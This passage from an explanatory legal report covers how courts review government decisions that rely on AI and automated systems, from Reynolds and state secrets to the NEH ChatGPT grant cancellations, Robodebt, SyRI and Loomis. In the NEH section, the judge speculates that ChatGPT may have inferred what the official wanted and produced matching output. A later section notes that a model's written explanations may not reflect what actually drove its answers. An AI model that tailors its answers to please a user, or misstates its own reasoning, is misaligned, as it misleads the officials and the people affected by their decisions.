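Collyer let Zaidan's fellow claimant, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue because he described five near misses from air strikes in Syria. The government then claimed the state secrets privilege, and she dismissed his case too. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2021 that Kareem also lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American and aimed at him.

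### Which court

Some statutes name the only court that may hear a challenge and set a short deadline. The Defense Department used two statutes against Anthropic in March 2026. One, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a company that receives notice of its exclusion 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other statute has no such clause, so Anthropic took that dispute to a federal trial court in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

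The California court set aside one designation on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The statutes explain much of the difference. The National Law Review notes that the statute in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the D.C. Circuit case covers manipulation by "any person", which that court's majority read as requiring no bad motive. Whether the courts would have agreed on the same wording is unknown, because neither could rule on the other's statute.

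Anthropic needed to win in both courts. The government "only had to win once" to create risks for contractors that use the company's models, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 13 November 2026. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

Requiring claimants to use a single named court produces quick, uniform rulings and stops them from choosing a friendly judge. But if that court is an appeals court, it hears no witnesses and works from the agency's file, so the claimant has less chance to test the facts. In Britain, human rights claims against the intelligence services generally have to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can at least demand documents.

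### The agency's file

US courts mostly judge an agency on its administrative record. This rule stops judges from using hindsight and officials from inventing better reasons after someone sues.

At the July hearing, Judge Rita Lin said she could see nothing in the government's record from 27 February, when the President and Hegseth announced their measures, about whether Anthropic posed a threat. The department's written risk analysis was dated 2 March. The government also relied on the fact that an Anthropic official had questioned the use of the company's product in a military operation. The government had not explained the official's question in its papers, and when Lin asked what it was, its lawyer told her it was unsuitable for the public record.

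The government relied on the same rule when Lin asked whether agencies had expanded their use of Claude since March, which would be strange if they considered Anthropic a saboteur. The government's lawyer objected that anything after the decision was outside the record, and that the answer was confidential. Lin said that later conduct can reveal intent. Parloff records that Anthropic's lawyer suggested discussing the matter privately with the judge, but did not want this to delay a ruling.

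Claimants can sometimes go beyond the record if they make a strong showing of bad faith. In 2019, emails and testimony from outside the record helped convince the US Supreme Court that the Commerce Department's stated reason for wanting to add a citizenship question to the census was contrived. English courts rely more on a duty of candour, which requires a public body to explain its decision fully and frankly, including the parts that hurt its case.

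AI makes it harder to determine what information an agency had when it made a decision. If an official made a decision after reading a model's two-page summary of 4,000 intercepted messages, the record might include only the summary. A judge could then find the decision reasonable based on a summary that misrepresented the messages.

### The accident report in *Reynolds*

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber was testing secret electronic equipment when one of its engines caught fire. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people on board, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

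The Air Force first relied on its own regulations, which kept such reports confidential. After the trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim of privilege, saying the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that it could not release the material "without seriously hampering national security". He offered to let the widows question the surviving crew about anything unclassified.

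Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show him the documents so that he could check the claim. According to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953*, the Air Force refused even that and maintained that only the government could decide what to withhold. Kirkpatrick therefore treated the facts on negligence as established in the widows' favour and awarded them $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him.

In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision and set out the procedure that US courts still follow. The head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim of privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. How far the judge probes depends on how badly the party seeking the evidence needs it, but no need overrides the privilege once the judge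 is satisfied that secrets are at stake. At that point the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even in private.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that courts could not abandon control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but he accepted the Air Force's claim without any justice reading the report. He reasoned that the country was rearming and that a report on a plane carrying secret equipment would probably mention the equipment. He also thought the widows could have questioned the crew instead. In a criminal trial, a government that withholds evidence the defence needs may have to let the defendant go, but Vinson saw no reason to apply that rule where the government was being sued. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of their original award.

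Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. Early in 2000 she learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered the one about Waycross. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it referred to "secret electronic gear" without giving details. The rest dealt with the negligence behind the accident, which had nothing to do with the secret project. Investigators had found, among other things, that the Air Force had not modified the plane as its own technical orders required.

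The families asked the courts to set aside the settlement for fraud, but lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), a Third Circuit panel that included then-Judge Samuel Alito held that the Air Force's claim could reasonably be read as covering the workings of the B-29. On that reading the claim was true, so there was no perjury. The judges also noted that the report named an electronics squadron and stated that the mission needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. They thought nobody could be sure, fifty years later, which details a Soviet spy would have wanted.

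In *Herring v. United States*, its brief opposing a further appeal, the Department of Justice added that the widows' own lawyers had read the claim just as broadly in their Supreme Court brief in *Reynolds*. That is a fair point, and the bar for proving fraud after half a century is high. But the procedure failed them. A judge who had read the report could have blacked out the squadron and the altitude and given the widows the pages about the engine.

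When a court accepts the state secrets privilege today, it removes the evidence from the case. The claim can continue if the claimant has enough other evidence, but the court dismisses it if the government would need secrets to defend itself. In 2021 an appeals court ended a challenge to internet surveillance because of the privilege, even though it thought the claimant, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had produced enough evidence of standing to justify a trial on that point. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had replaced the privilege with private review by a judge. The claimants were Muslims in California who accused the FBI of sending an informant into their mosques.

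### Who may see the secret evidence

*Reynolds* does not bar judges from reading secret documents privately, and they sometimes do. Private review is the simplest safeguard and would have been enough for the widows, whose judge needed only to find out what was in a report. But the judge hears only one side's explanation of the material. If a case depended on how a model had selected 500 people for surveillance, a judge reading the logs alone might not notice that the selection closely matched attendance at a few mosques.

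A closed hearing keeps the government's secret evidence in the case, so the government can also use it in its defence. A special advocate represents the excluded party and can challenge the evidence. In *Al Rawi* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not create such hearings for ordinary civil trials. Parliament then authorised them in the Justice and Security Act 2013.

After reading the secret material, the special advocate normally cannot discuss it with the person concerned. The material might show, for example, that the person's phone was outside a suspect's flat every Tuesday. She might be able to explain that she teaches piano upstairs, but nobody is allowed to ask her. In 2009 the House of Lords partly addressed this problem for people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects without trial. It ruled that they must be told enough about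 the allegations to instruct their advocate properly. In 2011, when the government proposed to extend closed hearings, 57 special advocates responded that the procedure was inherently unfair.

A recent British case shows that a closed procedure can bring unlawful conduct to light but may leave the claimant knowing little about it. In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Mr Vincent Kearney and British Broadcasting Corporation v Chief Constable* (2025), MI5, the domestic intelligence service, conceded that it had unlawfully obtained a journalist's phone data in 2006 and 2009 while looking for his sources. The Counsel to the Tribunal, a lawyer who sees the secret material and assists the judges rather than representing the complainant, agreed with MI5 on what could be disclosed openly.

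Kearney still did not know how many applications MI5 had made, which periods they covered or what data it had received. His barrister argued that he could not make a proper case for compensation without this information, and that the body that had broken the law was deciding what its victim could know. MI5's barrister replied that more detail would endanger national security and that Kearney's disadvantage was part of the procedure Parliament had chosen.

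### The records a reviewer needs

Kearney's case also shows why records matter. An automatic process had deleted the phone data years before he complained, but MI5 still had details of its applications. These showed that the 2006 paperwork did not mention that he was a journalist, which helped to establish the breach.

For a decision that involved a frontier model, a reviewer would want at least the following.

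| Record | What it can prove | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | What officials asked the model to do | The best evidence of their purpose |
| Outputs | What the official read before acting | Any way to tell whether the official followed or ignored the model |
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the output | A fair test, since another version may answer differently |
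| Source data | What the model worked from and how the agency acquired it | The link between unlawful collection and the result |
| Access logs | Who used the system, when and about whom | Unauthorised searches, and the names of people who might sue |
| Human approvals, with times | Who approved the action and what they had seen | Proof that a human decided anything |

The times can matter more than the signatures. If one official approved 300 names in ten minutes, she spent two seconds on each.

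Even a complete set of prompts will not always reproduce an output, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Developers also retire old versions, so an agency that wants to defend its decisions later should arrange for the developer to preserve the version it used. A claimant might also have to ask the agency, a cloud company and the developer for different parts of one log. At Lin's hearing, the government's lawyer explained that several agencies had no contract with Anthropic and used Claude through a cloud company.

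It is hard to decide how long to keep these records, because a permanent archive of surveillance queries would itself threaten privacy. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months once those duties apply, but six months would have been too short to help Kearney. A sensible compromise is to delete personal data early and keep the approvals, prompts and version numbers for much longer, with names masked.

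US courts do little to punish routine deletion. If a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved, a federal judge may presume that the evidence was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Forgetting to switch off an automatic deletion schedule will rarely count as intent. A claimant's lawyer should therefore first send a written demand to preserve the logs.

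### Trade secrets and the presumption that computers work

Sometimes a system's supplier keeps challengers from getting the evidence they need. The Houston school district used software from SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it relied on these estimates when deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated the method as a trade secret. The teachers' union sued, but its expert could not reproduce the estimates with the limited access the court's rules allowed him.

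In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers take their due process claim to trial. A teacher had no meaningful way to check that her score was right, and the district did not verify the scores either. Smith did not order SAS to publish its method. He reasoned that if a public body bases high-stakes decisions on a secret algorithm that denies people due process, the court should overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

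This seems right. A company may keep its secrets, but the government then cannot use the product for decisions that people have a right to contest. The ruling came from one trial court, though, and concerned people who already knew that software had scored them.

English criminal courts have had a different problem, convicting people on the basis of faulty computer data. The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by the company now known as Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. The system sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Over about sixteen years, courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

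Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical. It thought that most faults are obvious and that a prosecutor should not need an engineer to vouch for every till receipt. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

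The defendant must therefore find evidence of a fault, which the other side usually holds. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data and error records before her trial in 2010. The judges let the trial go ahead without them. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal cleared her and 38 others in April 2021, after a civil judge had found that Horizon contained many bugs and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

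Reform of the presumption has been slower. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible changes, and courts were still applying the presumption at the time. Any replacement will need a better test than whether the computer was working, because a language model can run as its developer intended and still describe a meeting that never happened.

### A worked checklist

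In the earlier example, an intelligence agency bought location records for 20 million phones and used a model to identify who attends a particular mosque. The mosque's treasurer, an American citizen in Ohio, suspects surveillance because border officers now question her every time she returns from abroad.

1. **Is there a legal limit?** Probably. She can argue that the purchase was a search without a warrant, which no court has settled, and that the agency chose her for her religion, which is the stronger claim if she can prove it.
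2. **Can she show an injury?** The questioning is an injury, but she cannot connect it to the model or the purchased data. Under *Clapper* her challenge to the programme most likely stops here. Suppose, however, that a journalist sends her a leaked spreadsheet from the agency with her name on it.
3. **What decision is she challenging?** A court will not review the agency's use of AI in general. She should challenge the decision to put her on the list, and plead the Constitution directly in case that decision does not count as final.
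4. **Which court, and by when?** No special statute covers purchased data, so she can use the federal trial court in Ohio and normally has six years. If the government had barred her from flying, she might have to go to an appeals court within 60 days.
5. **Do the records exist?** She needs the query, the output and the approval. If the agency deleted its logs on schedule, she can show that she was on the list but perhaps not why, and her religion claim fails for lack of proof.
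6. **Will the government claim the state secrets privilege?** Almost certainly. The leak does not waive the privilege, because only the government can do that. If the judge accepts the claim and the agency would need secret evidence to defend itself, the case ends here, possibly without the judge having read the logs.
7. **Who tests the secret evidence?** If the case survives, the judge may inspect the logs privately, but the treasurer has no right to a special advocate.

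A woman in the same position in Birmingham could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without having the spreadsheet. The tribunal could require the agency to produce the query and the approval, and decide whether they were lawful. If it found in the agency's favour, she would receive a one-sentence decision and still not know whether she had ever been on a list.

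## What courts have decided about automated government decisions

Courts in several countries have struck down automated government decisions. In nearly all of these cases, the claimants could easily tell there was something to challenge, because the government had sent them a letter, passed a public statute or parked a camera van in a shopping street. The rulings are therefore better evidence of how judges decide such cases than of how often such cases reach court.

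### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The clearest ruling on a general-purpose model is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds historians, museums and archives. In March 2025 two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the President's office, came to the NEH to review grants it had awarded under President Biden. The new President had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of judging humanities projects.

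NEH staff had already rated each grant for its connection to DEI. Justin Fox, one of the two men, wanted reasons to cancel grants that the staff had marked as having no connection. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term, and never opened the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion, the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

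Fox put the answers into a spreadsheet for the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that it was "your decision". The DOGE staff refused. Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent more than 1,400 termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

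ChatGPT's outputs were not the basis for all of DOGE's grant cancellations, although *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) says they were. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled as related to DEI. DOGE cancelled the rest because they dated from the Biden years.

McMahon found three breaches. First, DOGE had made the decision, but Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, and no statute gave DOGE any. Second, the decision breached the First Amendment, which forbids the government to withdraw a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint. The government argued that it need not pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that Congress can decide what to fund, but Congress had not excluded these subjects and had told the agency to support work on minority cultures.

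The third breach was of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In hundreds of cases, the only reason ChatGPT gave for flagging a project was that it concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race".

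McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026, thirteen months after the government sent the termination letters. She declared the terminations unlawful, ordered the government to rescind the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the grant money, and recovering that might require a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims.

McMahon's judgment does not bind other judges, and the government had 60 days from its entry to appeal. In 2025 she dismissed the claimants' complaints about the closing of NEH offices and programmes, and one claimant appealed on 1 August that year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The American Council of Learned Societies (2026) announced that the appeals court would hear argument on 29 May 2026. That appeal does not concern the use of ChatGPT.

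### The defence that the model decided

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the government to a lawyer who files invented citations and then blames the software. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale.

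The defence also had a logical weakness. If Fox simply followed the model, the reasons in its output were the only reasons for the decision. If he made up his own mind afterwards, his own reasons counted, but under oath he gave much the same ones.

Ascher's main lesson is that language models are tools, which an agency can use well or badly but cannot treat as decision-makers. He recommends that agencies use them only where an accountable official can meaningfully check the work, so an agency that cannot tell whether an output is right should not rely on it, however fast the model is.

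A judge would face a harder case if an official had read each of the model's answers, rejected a quarter of them and written a sentence about each of the rest. The judge could not then assume that the agency had adopted all of the model's reasons, and might have to examine the decisions one at a time. Such a review would not have made the NEH cancellations lawful, because the question put to the model was itself unlawful.

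In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. A tax official had entered details into a computer template and had not checked the finished letter. Australia's Full Federal Court held, by two votes to one, that the tax office had made no decision to waive the interest, because nobody there had reached that conclusion. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the law had to keep up with the way agencies now make decisions.

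The majority's approach would be alarming if applied to a fully automated agency, because a claimant who could find no human decision might have no decision to challenge. McMahon's approach avoids this problem by treating whatever an agency sends out in reliance on its software as the agency's own act.

### Simple rules on a large scale

Some of the most damaging systems to reach a court used no meaningful AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It identified them by dividing a person's annual income, taken from tax office data, by 26 and assuming that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

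A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as if she hid her earnings and owes the money back.

Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned each fortnight, and the government needed evidence of a debt before it could demand payment. Average income was not sufficient evidence. The government conceded this in the case of Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about A$1,700 it had seized, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid on 27 November 2019. The government later agreed to refund such debts. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

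A judge could have checked the fault in Robodebt by hand, so technical difficulty does not explain a delay of more than four years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against the scheme in individual appeals, but the department did not challenge those rulings in court, where a loss would have set a precedent. When another woman, Madeleine Masterton, sued in 2019, the government dropped its claim that she owed money, which made her case moot.

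South Africa's case also involved simple checks. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with no income. From April 2022, regulations required applicants to apply online, and software then checked their bank accounts and government databases. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start of the scheme to 5.6 million in 2022.

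One check treated any bank deposit as a sign of income, so a loan from a cousin or money held for someone else could disqualify an applicant. The databases were out of date and full of errors, and applicants the system rejected could appeal only online.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants argued that the rules denied people their constitutional right to social assistance. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several of the regulations invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026. Gaffley stresses that the ruling does not make automated decisions unlawful in themselves. He worries that a government victory on appeal would put digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards.

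### Powers drawn too widely

European courts have mostly asked whether the law that authorises a system limits it tightly enough. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that interferes with private life needs a clear legal basis and a proportionate reason.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. It could combine 17 categories of data, including people's debts, employment and housing, and flag those who seemed worth investigating. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the legislation behind it. They suspected SyRI used deep learning, a form of machine learning in which the program finds its own patterns. The government said SyRI only compared data using fixed rules, but would not disclose the risk model because fraudsters might adapt to it.

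The District Court of The Hague could not tell which side was right, but it could decide the case without knowing. On 5 February 2020 it ruled that the legislation breached the right to private life because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI chose people. It also could not rule out a risk of discrimination. It declared that the legislation had no binding force, and the government did not appeal. The government's secrecy counted against it in this case, whereas in *Reynolds*, the American case about the crashed bomber, secrecy had defeated the claimants.

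Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the technology more closely, though it still ruled on legislation rather than the software itself. Police in the state of Hesse used software from the American company Palantir to link their databases and search for connections between people. The claimants did not have to prove that police had searched for them, because German law let them challenge the statute directly. On 16 February 2023, the court held that Hesse's statute and a similar one in Hamburg violated the right to control one's personal data.

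The statutes set almost no limits on the kinds of data police could feed in or the methods they could use to analyze it. The court reasoned that police need stronger grounds for searches that can reveal more. It singled out self-learning systems as especially dangerous; Hesse did not use any, but its statute would have allowed them. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to rewrite its own, with restrictions on use in the meantime.

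The British case involved machine learning. From 2017 South Wales Police used cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the practice after the cameras probably scanned him twice, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest. He lost in the High Court, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds.

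The judges found that the rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the force's data protection assessment was defective. The force had also breached its duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how its policies affect different groups, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges did not find that it was. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, and the judges held that commercial secrecy, though understandable, did not release the police from that duty.

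Bridges lost on proportionality. The court thought the effect on him was slight, since the system deleted his data almost immediately, and it refused to give that effect more weight because the system had also scanned everyone else in the crowd. It ordered only a declaration that the use had been unlawful, which left the police free to start again under better rules. In a later British case, Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly matched to a watchlist in 2024, and Silkie Carlo, a privacy campaigner, challenged the force's policy, arguing that it still gave officers too much freedom over where to use the technology.

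### The risk score in *Loomis*

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and in 2013 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a program that uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis a high risk. COMPAS is a statistical model, more complex than a fixed rule but much simpler than a modern language model, and its owner kept secret how much weight the program gave each factor.

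In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's three objections to the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing. He argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it, that COMPAS took account of his sex, and that it described groups of people like him and not him personally. He could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, and the sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court found that treating men and women separately made the predictions more accurate.

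But the court barred sentencing judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the report to carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies suggest the scores treat minorities unfairly. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The warnings are a weak remedy because a judge who reads "high risk" next to a warning that the score may be unreliable cannot know how far to discount it. The ruling still has a plausible defence. Judges have always guessed whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can inspect their intuition either, and a tested score might do better. But Wisconsin had not yet finished testing whether COMPAS worked on the state's own population.

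### How long the rulings took

| Case | Type of system | Legal limit | Result | In use from | Judgment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants, US | General-purpose model | Free speech, equal protection, statutory authority | Terminations unlawful | March 2025 | May 2026 | 1 year 2 months |
| Social grant, South Africa | Simple rules and database checks | Constitutional right to social assistance | Regulations invalid; appeal | April 2022 | January 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
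| *Bridges*, Wales | Machine learning | Privacy, data protection, equality duty | Use unlawful | May 2017 | August 2020 | 3 years 3 months |
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | Statistical score | Due process | Use allowed, with warnings | 2012 | July 2016 | About 4 years |
| Robodebt, Australia | Simple rule | Social security statute | Debt invalid | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| Police data analysis, Hesse | Database linking and search | Right to control personal data | Statute unconstitutional | July 2018 | February 2023 | 4 years 7 months |
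| SyRI, Netherlands | Fixed rules, according to the government | Privacy | Legislation not binding | January 2014 | February 2020 | 6 years 1 month |

The dates for Hesse, South Africa and SyRI are when the relevant legislation took effect. Police in Hesse and grant officials in South Africa had started using some of the technology earlier, so the delays given for those two cases are, if anything, understated.

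The median delay is about four years. Four years before McMahon's judgment, ChatGPT did not exist. A court that takes that long to rule on a frontier model will usually be ruling on one that the agency has already replaced, and the agency may argue that the new one is different. (A ruling on the legal basis survives such a change better than a ruling on how one version behaved.)

The NEH case was fast for reasons that may not recur. DOGE made all the cancellations within three days, which gave the claimants a single event to challenge, and well-organised associations sued within six weeks. McMahon had issued a preliminary injunction by 25 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Blocked From Canceling Grants at Humanities Endowment* (2025). Interim orders can matter more to the people affected than the final ruling.

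These seven cases all reached a judgment, so they leave out disputes in which the government withdrew the system first, as governments often do when they expect to lose. In August 2020 Britain's Home Office scrapped a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, shortly before a court was due to examine it, so no judge ever ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

### Whether a judge needs to understand the model

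One view is that judges need no technical knowledge to review automated decisions, because they assess a decision's legal basis, reasons and proportionality. The cases mostly support this view. The Hague court decided the SyRI case without learning how the system worked, and the German court judged what a statute permitted.

The NEH case is the best evidence. When McMahon granted the preliminary injunction, she had seen nothing about ChatGPT but already thought the government had probably violated the First Amendment. The government's first administrative record contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. She ordered the government to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more. From those documents and the testimony, she learned who had given the orders. This changed her mind on whether DOGE had acted without authority, a claim that had looked likely to fail the year before.

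Because ChatGPT and similar tools are known to make things up, the judge speculated that it might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and produced output to match. That is plausible, but the ruling does not depend on it. She held that the labels' accuracy made no difference, because DOGE cancelled a grant once it had the label.

The view works less well where the alleged breach lies in the model's own behaviour. In *Loomis* the defendant complained partly that the score might be wrong or unfair, and the court could not find out whether it was. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She would have accepted the developer's offer to file a brief, which the court had turned down.

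More information would not have settled every dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true at once, as an invented example shows.

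| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and later reoffend | 350 (70% of those rated high risk) | 140 (70% of those rated high risk) |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who does not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one as such a person in group B. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score of this kind can be equally reliable for both and also have equal error rates. A judge therefore has to know which kind of equality the law requires, and most statutes don't specify one.

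The NEH case was unusually easy because ChatGPT's output included its stated reasons in plain English. Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. A more ordinary system would leave no such evidence. For example, a visa office might ask a language model to flag applications with weak supporting documents, and the model might flag people with Nigerian surnames more often than others with identical papers. The request is neutral, and the officials may not intend to discriminate. The model's written explanations would mention only the documents, and they may not describe what actually produced the answer.

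Somebody would have to submit thousands of matched applications that differed only in the surname to prove the problem. Even that might not be enough in the United States, because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection generally forbids only intentional discrimination, and an official who did not know about the pattern did not intend it. English law can treat an unjustified difference in effect as unlawful without proof of intent, so the test results could be enough there.

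Courts that lack the expertise to assess a system can still ask whether the agency did its own tests. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal could not judge whether the cameras were biased, but it could easily see that the police had never checked. British forces then commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory reported in 2023 that it had found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the settings the police then used, but more false matches for Black faces at lower settings, which flag more people. Without technical help, a judge could not decide whether a force has chosen a lawful setting.

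## How far a court defers to the executive on national security

How much an American court defers to the government depends on what the government is claiming. Officials get little deference when they explain what a statute means, more when they explain why they acted, and most when they predict a danger to national security.

### Meaning, reasons and predictions

Between 1984 and 2024, a federal judge who found a statute ambiguous generally had to accept the agency's reading of it if that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had sued because the government made them pay for the observers it placed on their boats, under a statute that allowed observers but did not say who would pay for them in that fishery. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from an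 agency that knows the subject well. Congress may still leave a choice to the agency by using a word such as "appropriate", but ambiguity alone no longer gives the agency that choice.

The test for an agency's reasons is more lenient, and an agency can pass it without being right. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary and capricious, since officials had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

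Courts defer most to the executive's predictions about security. Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state after the Navy refused him a security clearance, citing his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not second-guess the refusal. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that granting a clearance requires predicting how someone will behave, that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that an outside body cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

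*Egan* concerned one board and one type of decision, but government lawyers cite it in a much wider range of security disputes. Blackmun wrote that courts hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has arguably done so when a statute defines a danger and lists the steps officials must take before acting on it.

Deference also has a limit when constitutional rights are at stake. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups, which the government had listed as terrorist organisations, how to pursue their aims peacefully. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. It accepted the executive's view that even harmless training frees a terrorist group's resources for violence. But it wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and that judges cannot defer to the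 government's reading of the First Amendment.

When the government excludes a supplier because it might sabotage a military system, the court decides what "sabotage" covers. It checks that officials considered the evidence and the alternatives, and it defers to their judgment about whether the supplier is likely to commit sabotage. The last two steps tend to overlap, because a prediction about a supplier depends on facts, such as whether it can access the system.

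### The dispute over Claude

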